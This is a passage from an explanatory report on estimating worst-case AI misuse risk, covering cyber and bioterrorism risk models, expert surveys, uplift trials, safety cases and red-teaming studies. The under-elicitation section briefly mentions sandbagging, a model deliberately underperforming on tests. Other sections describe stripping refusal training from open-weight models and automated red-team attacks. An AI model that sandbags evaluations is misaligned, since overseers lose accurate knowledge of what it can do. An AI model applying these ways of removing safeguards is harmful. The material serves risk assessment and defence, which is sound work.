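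Murray and colleagues used two sets of 40 tasks for the nine scenarios. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real flaws that companies had paid people to find. They compared expected losses without AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with a hypothetical model that could solve every task. The best AI of October 2025 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks.

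Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The organisers approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then reconsider them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from five invented experts simulated by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

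Expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios, and they rose further with the hypothetical model. At the October 2025 level, expected losses from phishing by amateurs increased the most. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and neither the number of attacks nor the damage from each consistently accounted for most of the increase.

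In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts said that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the average.

The three-point formula from the previous section shows how this happens. Suppose the harm per attack has a low value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a high value of 21, so its mean is (1 + 8 + 21) / 6, or 5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess at 2 but gives a range of 1 to 3, the mean falls to 2 and the estimated risk drops by 60%. The narrower range leaves out the very high values, which matter most in a worst-case estimate.

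Both human and simulated experts assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6% on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply when analysts combine the estimates to calculate total risk, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. Murray and colleagues say that the simulated results may be systematically too low, which would affect eight of their nine scenarios.

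The human experts also became more uncertain about extreme losses as the AI became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. In the human results, the average harm was higher than the harm in at least three quarters of the outcomes, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm.

Murray and colleagues again recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because people struggle to judge their size and likelihood by intuition. They add that decision-makers might prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a given amount. For now, they advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

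Some of the models' other assumptions probably make the estimates too high. They assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's abilities, as if safeguards always failed, and that defenders don't improve their protection in response. It is hard to say whether these errors outweigh the effect of the simulated experts' narrow ranges.

Murray and colleagues modelled only nine scenarios. They say their method is designed to map all possible risk scenarios, but also that the range of risks is too large to model in full. An attack that nobody attempts today has no attackers in the estimate without AI, and multiplying zero by any increase still gives zero, so assessors would have to estimate the number of future attackers from scratch. Murray and colleagues say that completely new threats would need a different approach to risk modelling.

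### Deaths from a biological attack

There is much less evidence for estimating the harm from deliberately caused epidemics than from cyberattacks, which have left a record of losses. In GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti estimated the risk of such epidemics using historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events.

The estimate covers attackers who work alone. It assumes that AI increases the share of science and engineering graduates with a specified laboratory ability by ten percentage points and also helps them plan. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti calculates that this increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion.

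An increase of 0.85 percentage points equals about one extra epidemic every 118 years. Most years would have no deaths, but an epidemic could kill far more than 12,000 people.

The $100 billion biological figure is an annual average and works out at about $8 million per death. Halstead and Righetti's comparable figure for worms, the increase in expected damage, is $1–10 billion a year. The worst case for worms is also $100 billion, but that is the economic damage from one extreme attack.

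Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the biological estimate. Their median forecasts were similar to Righetti's, although all the forecasts were very uncertain. People who review a finished estimate can anchor on it, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The worm study avoided this problem by withholding the authors' estimates, but Halstead and Righetti later decided they should have shared them, because doing so would have made it easier to see why people disagreed.

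GovAI's main estimates exclude groups and governments, and they are not a worst case even for lone attackers. Righetti estimated higher damage in scenarios where AI or other tools provide more advanced abilities, and much lower damage where protective measures are in place.

### Experts' views on broad categories of risk

A survey can also ask about whole categories of harm without specifying the attack. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, with three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Participants rated severity only for risks in areas they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

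For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this first assuming that companies and governments take no new measures specific to AI, and then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an equally serious loss of something less measurable, such as democratic government.

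| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures (95% interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, five still had a chance above 10%, and all 24 had at least a 5% chance.

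The row for weapons and cyberattacks is the closest to an estimate for misuse. The dangerous capabilities category also includes misuse, along with accidents and AI systems that act against people's goals. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories overlap, since an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either. Adding the percentages would therefore count some catastrophes twice. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they point out that the risks are probably correlated.

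The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average view. They are narrower than the spread of views among individual experts, who differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. Saeri and colleagues stress that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The definition of catastrophe also combines very different events. Its financial threshold is a loss of $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so ordinary AI-assisted crime might add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues had raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks already exceeded that amount. The level below catastrophic ended at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fit neither level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge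 that the financial threshold and the others may not represent equally serious harm.

Another objection is that people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues accept both points but argue that forecasters without specialist knowledge could not distinguish between 24 technical risks. They also say that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures (0.01–0.35% by 2030), but one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so comparing the figures does little to show who is right.

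### What the estimates assume

The four studies answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Main assumption | Quantity estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI on worms | A quarter of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits with AI | Increase in expected economic damage from the first major worm | $1–10 billion a year |
| Murray and colleagues | Attackers have full access to AI with given test results | Change in expected losses in nine scenarios | Increase in seven at the October 2025 level |
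| GovAI on bioterrorism | Ten percentage points more graduates have a specified ability, and AI helps them plan | Increase in expected deaths from lone attackers | 12,000 a year |
| Saeri and colleagues | No new measures specific to AI | Chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by late 2030 | 21% |

The first three estimates apply only if AI reaches a stated level of ability, so an assessor also needs evidence about what a model can do. The survey of 272 experts set no such condition, so its participants had to judge both how quickly AI would improve and how people would misuse it. A single percentage doesn't show which judgement made an expert pessimistic.

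None of the studies bounds the total harm from misuse. The worm and bioterrorism estimates each cover one kind of attack, and Murray and colleagues cover nine. Adding them together would mix economic losses with deaths and still omit attacks outside those scenarios. The survey's category of weapons and cyberattacks is broad enough to include unlisted attack routes, but the answers account for them only if participants considered them, which the fault-tree experiments suggest people do poorly. The survey's top harm level also has no upper limit, so two million deaths and two billion would both count as catastrophic.

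Halstead and Righetti do not claim to cover all cyber risks, and say that future work should examine other scenarios. They defend rough numbers by arguing that unaided intuition is also biased and that even an order-of-magnitude estimate can guide a decision. These are good reasons for developers to use the worm estimate to justify testing for one dangerous ability, but not to treat $1–10 billion a year as the total cost of misuse if a model has that ability, because the same model might also help with attacks that the estimate leaves out.

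## Testing the most a model could contribute to misuse

Assessors need to measure what a model can do before applying most of these estimates to it, and the measurements could also help them account for attacks that nobody has listed. If every seriously harmful project includes some very difficult work, and a model can't help with that work, it matters less which project a person has in mind. Assessors could then test a few hard skills instead of trying to think of every attack.

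Testing a model on the hard steps only works if those steps are what stops people. Suppose a project has one hard step and two easier ones. Someone working alone has a 10% chance of completing the hard step and a 50% chance of completing each of the others, so their overall chance is 2.5%. A model that is useless for the hard step but raises the chance at each easier step to 90% brings the total to 8.1%, more than three times as high. A model that fails the hard tests may therefore still help people a lot if they already have some chance at the hard step, though it can do little for people who have none.

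### The inability argument

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given setting. It shows how a developer could use an inability argument, which holds that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks because it lacks the necessary capabilities, even without safeguards. Each claim is supported by more specific claims, down to individual test results.

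Evaluators can't safely have a model carry out real attacks, so they test it on proxy tasks, such as puzzles from hacking competitions. Good performance on these tasks tends to go with skill at real attacks. To set a pass mark, evaluators need to know how people of different skill levels do on the same tasks without the model. A low score then suggests that the model would add little to misuse, as long as several assumptions hold.

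| Inference | Assumption | How a low score could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the model's best performance | Evaluators brought out everything the model can do | Later users have better tools or make more attempts |
| From the task to the real skill | The task is a good proxy | The task tests a part of the skill where the model happens to be weak |
| From the skill to help for an attacker | Attackers gain no more than the tests suggest | People supply what the model lacks |
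| From the tested attacks to all attacks | The tests cover every important kind of attack | The model is good at something nobody tested |
| From help to harm | A little help does only a little harm | A little help reaches a very large number of people |

It is especially hard to show that the tests cover every important kind of attack. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the "easiest" attacks, which need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that can't help a beginner with a basic attack is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That would extend the result to attacks nobody has listed, but only if attacks rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for AI models as for people.

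For attacks unlike any seen before, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release rather than on the model's inability. They accept that assessors may be unable to foresee such attacks, let alone test for them. If one appeared, the developer would revise the safety case or withdraw the model. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm could come faster than the developer can respond, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may not catch misuse of a downloaded model in time. Even the list of familiar attacks may have gaps, because governments keep some methods secret.

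Uncertainty about completeness has been called "perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases". An argument that a model is unable to cause harm covers an unlisted route of attack only if that route needs a skill that assessors have tested. Assessors may have overlooked a route because it avoids the steps they expected to be hard.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised earlier developers for judging possible harm by how often the released version refused. Before the release, they adapted copies of gpt-oss to perform as well as possible in biology and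 cybersecurity, and tested those copies. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues mainly compared their results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared the biology results with those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

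On OpenAI's four biology tests, the adapted model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1. It scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and every model failed every exercise on a simulated computer network unless it received hints.

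According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the adapted model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They thought the release might add slightly to the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. In their paper's version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they say the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited.

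The "worst case" in this study is the model's highest test performance, not the damage someone could do with it. A result weaker than o3's is reassuring only to the extent that o3 is safe, and o3 was already strong in biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Wallace and colleagues did not adapt the other open-weight models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. The comparison was cautious in that respect. But they warn that a series of releases could raise the total risk even if each adds little, which is the "boiling frog" problem that Williams and colleagues described.

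The biology scores also cast doubt on testing only the easiest attacks. The adapted model outscored human experts on one set of long written questions but scored far below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. When a model's abilities are this uneven, its failure at one task is weak evidence that it would fail at another that people find harder.

### Anthropic's planning trial

A model's own scores don't show what a person could do with its help, so some developers also run uplift trials. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) summarises a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The other group had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

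Plans written with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for the control group's, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times, below its threshold of 2.8. All the participants made critical errors. Plans written with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.70 times.

The measured uplift of 2.53 is only slightly below the threshold of 2.8. With a control score of 25%, the threshold corresponds to a score of 70%, seven percentage points above the result. Anthropic gives the score as 63% plus or minus 13 percentage points, which corresponds to an uplift between 2.0 and 3.0 if the control score is held at 25%. The summary doesn't give the number of participants, and a small trial couldn't reliably show whether the true value is above or below the threshold.

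A ratio also depends heavily on how well the control group does. If the control group had scored 40%, even a perfect plan would have scored only 2.5 times as high, so no model could have reached the threshold. As free tools on the internet improve, the ratio may fall even as the plans people write with the model get better.

The grade isn't a chance of success either, because a plan that earns 63% can still fail completely from one critical error. However, people with months to work on a plan might find errors that participants missed in two days. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell from its test results how much a model would help real attackers. It doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, it has to test proxies for the dangerous tasks, and experts disagree about how much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill gained through laboratory work.

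Anthropic did not take the result as proof that Claude Opus 4 was unable to help. It released the model with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, and called this a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

### From written plans to laboratory work

The largest public trial of hands-on skill gave a much lower estimate. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that modelled parts of a virology project. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

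Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting people's chances by about three quarters to more than doubling them.

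Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. The upper end of that interval matters more than the 1.4 for a worst-case estimate, but it applies only to beginners using mid-2025 models.

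Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. One explanation for the difference is that text can't replace hands-on skill, which would limit misuse in a way that better models might not change.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence against relying too heavily on that limit. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they reexamined the laboratory trial's records, focusing on a task with a planning step that participants could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having completed that step, and 12 of them (21%) later succeeded in the laboratory. But according to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could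 have worked in their final attempt, and 41% of those 29 succeeded.

People who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well with the right plan. But some failures that looked like a lack of practical skill were caused by bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. An assessor who assumed in 2025 that laboratory work would stop most beginners was therefore relying partly on model weaknesses that developers have since fixed.

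### What cyber tests leave out

Attackers also have to consider a model worth using. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that tests of a model's hacking ability give some idea of how reliably it can do a task, but not of how often criminals would use it or how much damage they would do. Criminals are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves them money, lets them attack more people at once, requires less skill or helps them avoid defences.

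One of their examples is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. AI models write convincing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another count of phishing fell sharply when a free service for registering web addresses closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite the theory that some scammers make their emails unconvincing on purpose, so that only the most gullible reply. A test of how well a model writes would then measure the wrong skill.

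Lukošiūtė and Swanda allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI, and figures from 2023 are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Profit also matters less in a worst-case estimate, because someone who wants to cause a disaster may not care about making money. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda's argument also implies that tests can make a model look safer than it is. If a model makes a familiar attack cheap enough to repeat against thousands of targets, it could do great harm without solving harder puzzles than its predecessor. Goemans and colleagues likewise call for methods that cover larger and more frequent attacks as well as more skilful ones.

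### Under-elicitation

Evaluators may also fail to bring out a model's best performance (under-elicitation), for example by writing weak prompts, giving the model poor tools or stopping after too few attempts. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test (sandbagging).

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) provides a harmless example. It gave AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked which experiment should come next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had knowledge they weren't using, so someone who knew what to ask could get better answers from the same model than the test measured.

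A larger computing budget can also improve results by allowing more attempts. A model that completes a task only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. In practice the gain is often smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and the user must be able to tell which attempt worked. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the hardest hacking puzzles.

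They also tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's performance on the cyber tests, but none added more than four percentage points. This suggests that they were close to the limit of what the methods they had in 2025 could achieve. But they acknowledge that their tools were fairly simple and that more elaborate ones had helped models in other studies.

Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep trying to improve a model's performance until no known method is likely to raise it much. However, states may have private data that let them get more out of a model than its evaluators could, and nobody can test with tools that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting cautious thresholds. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80, a developer might release it only if it scores below 60, leaving 20 points for later improvements. Someone still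 has to judge whether 20 points is enough. A developer that runs the model only on its own computers can repeat the tests when better tools appear and restrict the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict copies people already have, so the margin has to be enough for as long as people keep them.

### Where current models stand

By September 2026, Anthropic no longer argued that its strongest models were unable to contribute meaningfully to making known biological and chemical weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but places it below the threshold for novel weapons, with some uncertainty. The company put Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category later that month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the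 model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test listed and showed no sign of being able to develop new kinds of attack.

Even the judgement about novel weapons has become harder to make. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Claude Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if they had it without safeguards.

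Some weaker models can still be shown to be safe by arguing that they aren't capable of adding much to misuse. In its February report, Anthropic said that the models it releases with only basic safeguards add little catastrophic risk, even for people with full access to them. For the strongest models, the case for safety now depends on safeguards being switched on and working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse in such safeguards.

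## Red-teaming without a fixed list of harms

Capability tests and uplift trials measure performance on tasks chosen in advance. In red-teaming, people or programs play the adversary, and organisers can give them a model and let them choose which harms to look for. This is the most direct way to find routes to harm that nobody has listed, but most AI red teams work from a list.

### Checking a list or adding to it

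The glossary of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes structured red-teaming, which tests predefined categories of risk, from open-ended red-teaming, which aims to discover unknown risks. A structured team might try a hundred times to get a chatbot to help with fraud and report how many attempts succeeded. Developers can repeat that exercise on the next model and compare the results. An open-ended team's results are harder to compare, but they might include a harmful use that the developers had never considered.

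In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, 38 with human red-teamers and 190 automated. They sorted 26 of the human exercises by what the red-teamers had to look for. The organisers specified categories of harm in 21 of these and left the choice open in the other five.

Company policies contain little about open-ended red-teaming. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they commit to a process for finding new kinds of risk, and none got more than 10%. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three explains how. The scores cover published policies, not what companies actually do. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but the review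 gave no credit for practices that appear only in research papers, since a company may have dropped them.

### From war games to thriller writers

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces red-teaming to military war games, where a red team thought like the enemy to expose weaknesses in a plan. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea and simulated break-ins.

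The official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 blamed a "failure of imagination". After the attacks, US officials began inviting novelists and futurists to imagine themselves as America's adversaries, according to The New Republic's *Novel Approach*. DHS, the department behind the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, ran a programme called the Analytic Red Cell. *Homeland Security Employs Imagination* (2009), a blog summary of a 2004 Washington Post report, says the programme brought together about 20 people for a day at a time and divided them into small groups, each with a different question. Participants included philosophers, programmers and a pop musician.

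DHS also consulted SIGMA, a group of science-fiction writers. Its founder, Arlan Andrews, at first chose only writers with doctorates so that officials would take them seriously, according to ASIS International's *The Future of Threat Predictions* (2008). A DHS official quoted in WNYC Studios' *Science Fiction in the National Interest* explained the invitation by saying that people who keep thinking the same way will keep getting the same results.

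Little is public about what these sessions achieved. Roll Call's *How Creative Thinking Could Help Prevent the Next 9/11* (2016) reports that the thriller writer Brad Thor, who took part in the Red Cell, called it extremely forward-thinking, but a participant's praise is weak evidence. OODA Loop, a security news site, lists some of the ideas that SIGMA's writers offered at a 2007 DHS conference, including new technology for mobile phones, but the list doesn't show whether any of them prevented an attack.

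OODA Loop also points out that a Tom Clancy novel from 1994 ends with an airliner crashing into the US Capitol. This is often taken as proof that novelists can foresee attacks, but it also shows that imagining an attack is not enough, since the idea was in print seven years before September 2001 and nobody had turned it into a defence that worked. People also easily remember the one plot that resembled a real attack and forget the many that didn't. In *Peggy Noonan and Movie-Plot Terrorist Threats*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls vivid, detailed scenarios of this kind "movie-plot threats". Vivid scenarios are easy to recall, which can make them seem more likely than they are.

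### People, time and judging

An open-ended exercise can find only what its participants can recognise. Feffer and colleagues report that organisers have used crowdworkers, members of the public and licensed professionals. Having a variety of participants matters more here than in a structured exercise, because people with similar training tend to think of similar attacks. None of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. A team without such experts can see that a model has answered a dangerous question but may not know whether the answer is right, so developers bring in specialists when they test whether a model could help with a novel weapon.

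Of the nine human exercises whose length Feffer and colleagues report, two took less than an hour, four took between a few hours and a few days, and three took weeks. In a short session, red-teamers are more likely to find harms that show up in a single answer. Of the 22 practitioners, 19 studied only single exchanges with a model, so they could not have found a harm that develops over a long conversation. Human red-teamers also usually work through a chat window, which increases the risk of under-elicitation when a model can use other software and carry out long tasks.

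Judging the findings is harder without a list. One of the practitioners fixed 22 categories before starting, which made the assessment systematic but left no obvious category for unexpected findings. Another collected real conversations first, then sorted them into six types. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that sorting afterwards can capture unanticipated risks but relies more on the researcher's judgement. Judges also have to separate real harm from apparent harm, since a model may respond to a dangerous request with instructions that are wrong or fictional.

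A finding then has to reach the people who estimate risk. They need to turn it into a scenario, judge who might attempt it and how much damage it would do, and check whether existing defences would stop it. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on committing to feed red-team findings into their risk models. A company that corrects only the answer the team found may leave the underlying attack route off its list.

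### How instructions affect what a red team finds

Organisers also have to give the team instructions. Some have written several hundred words of rules and definitions, while one exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly". Feffer and colleagues tested how much such differences matter by changing only the instructions.

They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and wrote versions of each that named one of three areas of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI model followed each version and produced 100 attempts to draw harmful responses from each of five other models, for 22,500 attempts in all. Another model graded the responses, of which 20,812 were usable.

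| What varied in the instructions | Versions compared | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Broad area / narrower type / one specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length | Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Worked examples | Without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Definitions of harm | Without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

All four differences were statistically significant, though significance is easier to reach with more than 20,000 attempts. The level of detail in the instructions had a small effect overall, and the effect varied by area. Naming one specific harm worked best for psychological harm, but in the other two areas the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific.

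Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the area of harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change in the model under test. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The area of harm that organisers choose therefore matters nearly as much as the model they test. But all the factors analysed together explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

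The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than they look, because rewriting the five original sets of instructions did not add, remove or change any examples. The gap of 7.3 percentage points is therefore between a few sets of instructions that also differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading proprietary model, but they did not test human red-teamers.

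The experiment also has limited relevance to uncatalogued routes, because even the broadest instructions named an area of harm. It measured how often a team finds what it is told to look for, not how often it discovers something else. Even so, Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that "an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed" doesn't depend on the exact percentages. When a red team reports few problems, readers need to see its instructions to judge how much that means.

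### Open search or narrower scenarios

Practitioners and some of the researchers who study them disagree about how wide the search should be. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that 20 of their 22 interviewees saw red-teaming as a search through a huge, undefined space. One described the space as every possible combination of text, which is far too large to cover. Another said that nobody can call a set of attacks representative, because new ones will always appear, and that the best anyone can do is cover as much of the space as possible. The practitioners therefore valued efficient searching and wanted to make many varied attempts.

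Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue for narrowing the search instead. They recommend scenarios that specify who is using the model, what they want and where they are using it. One of their examples is teenagers who treat a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. A search that ignores the setting can miss harms that depend on it, including harms from combining actions that are harmless separately.

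The argument for open search is that writing a scenario limits where a team looks. A team studying teenagers and chatbots, for example, is unlikely to discover a new way to disrupt a port. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues are mainly concerned with everyday harms to vulnerable people. Red-teamers can consult those people's communities, but they can't consult the victims of an attack that no one has thought of. The interviews describe what practitioners do but don't compare the results of the two approaches. Most of the interviewees were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry took part, so the sample may not reflect how large developers work.

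But the searches practitioners describe are often less open than they sound. Ten of the 22 practitioners reused existing datasets, along with the harm categories someone else had chosen. One said that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. Trying thousands of wordings for a fixed set of harms still tests only those harms, and more computing power would add wordings but no new attack routes.

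Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) take a position between the two in their RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They used scenarios but warned that too much standardisation produces defences that are "robust" only against a limited set of threats. They wanted to keep adding scenarios to reduce the chance of being badly wrong, rather than to find the right one.

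For a worst-case estimate, the most useful compromise seems to be a scenario that specifies the attacker and setting, so that the team has something concrete to work with, but leaves the target and method open. Organisers can change the scenarios and the people from one exercise to the next. The experiment on instructions doesn't settle how much detail to give, because more detail helped in one area of harm and hurt in two.

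### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton and colleagues used red teams to test whether access to a language model helped people plan a biological attack. Their main comparison had 12 teams of three people, spread across four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two had the internet and different language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

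Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the written plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its scores for biological and operational feasibility, so a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other.

| Access | Teams | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | 4.32 |
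| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | 5.11 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | 3.37 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means a gap at least this large would occur about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. None of the plans reached the "satisfactory" range, which starts at 7.

With so few teams, the exercise could have missed a substantial effect. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a model. The exercise had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the true improvement was at least about 1.4 points, or 40% of the average score without a model. The best team's performance matters most in a worst case, and an average can hide it. The highest score in the main comparison came from a team with a model, but this may have been luck, because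 there were twice as many teams with a model as without one.

The people on a team seemed to matter more than the model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different backgrounds, all with access to a model. The two with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of language-model specialists, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, but Mouton and colleagues put this down mainly to the team's own research. Only four experts scored that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

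The RAND exercise used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest and is not good evidence about current models. One of the models also refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured its safeguards and not what it could do without them. Mouton and colleagues cautioned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. In Anthropic's later planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored far higher than those without it, though the two exercises used different tasks and grading.

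### What a finding adds to a worst-case estimate

A single confirmed finding can prove a list was incomplete. In the earlier example, where the defender knew only about routes A and B, a red team that discovered route C would raise the worst-case estimate and change which route the defender protects. More precise figures for A and B could do neither. The new estimate would still be only a lower limit on the worst-case harm.

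Red teams can also find harmful combinations of capabilities, which assessors can miss when they rate each capability separately. An assessor might rate a model's translation, data analysis and message-writing as harmless without asking what someone could do with all three. People from different fields are more likely to notice such a combination if they work together, which is a good reason to put them on the same team instead of giving each field its own team.

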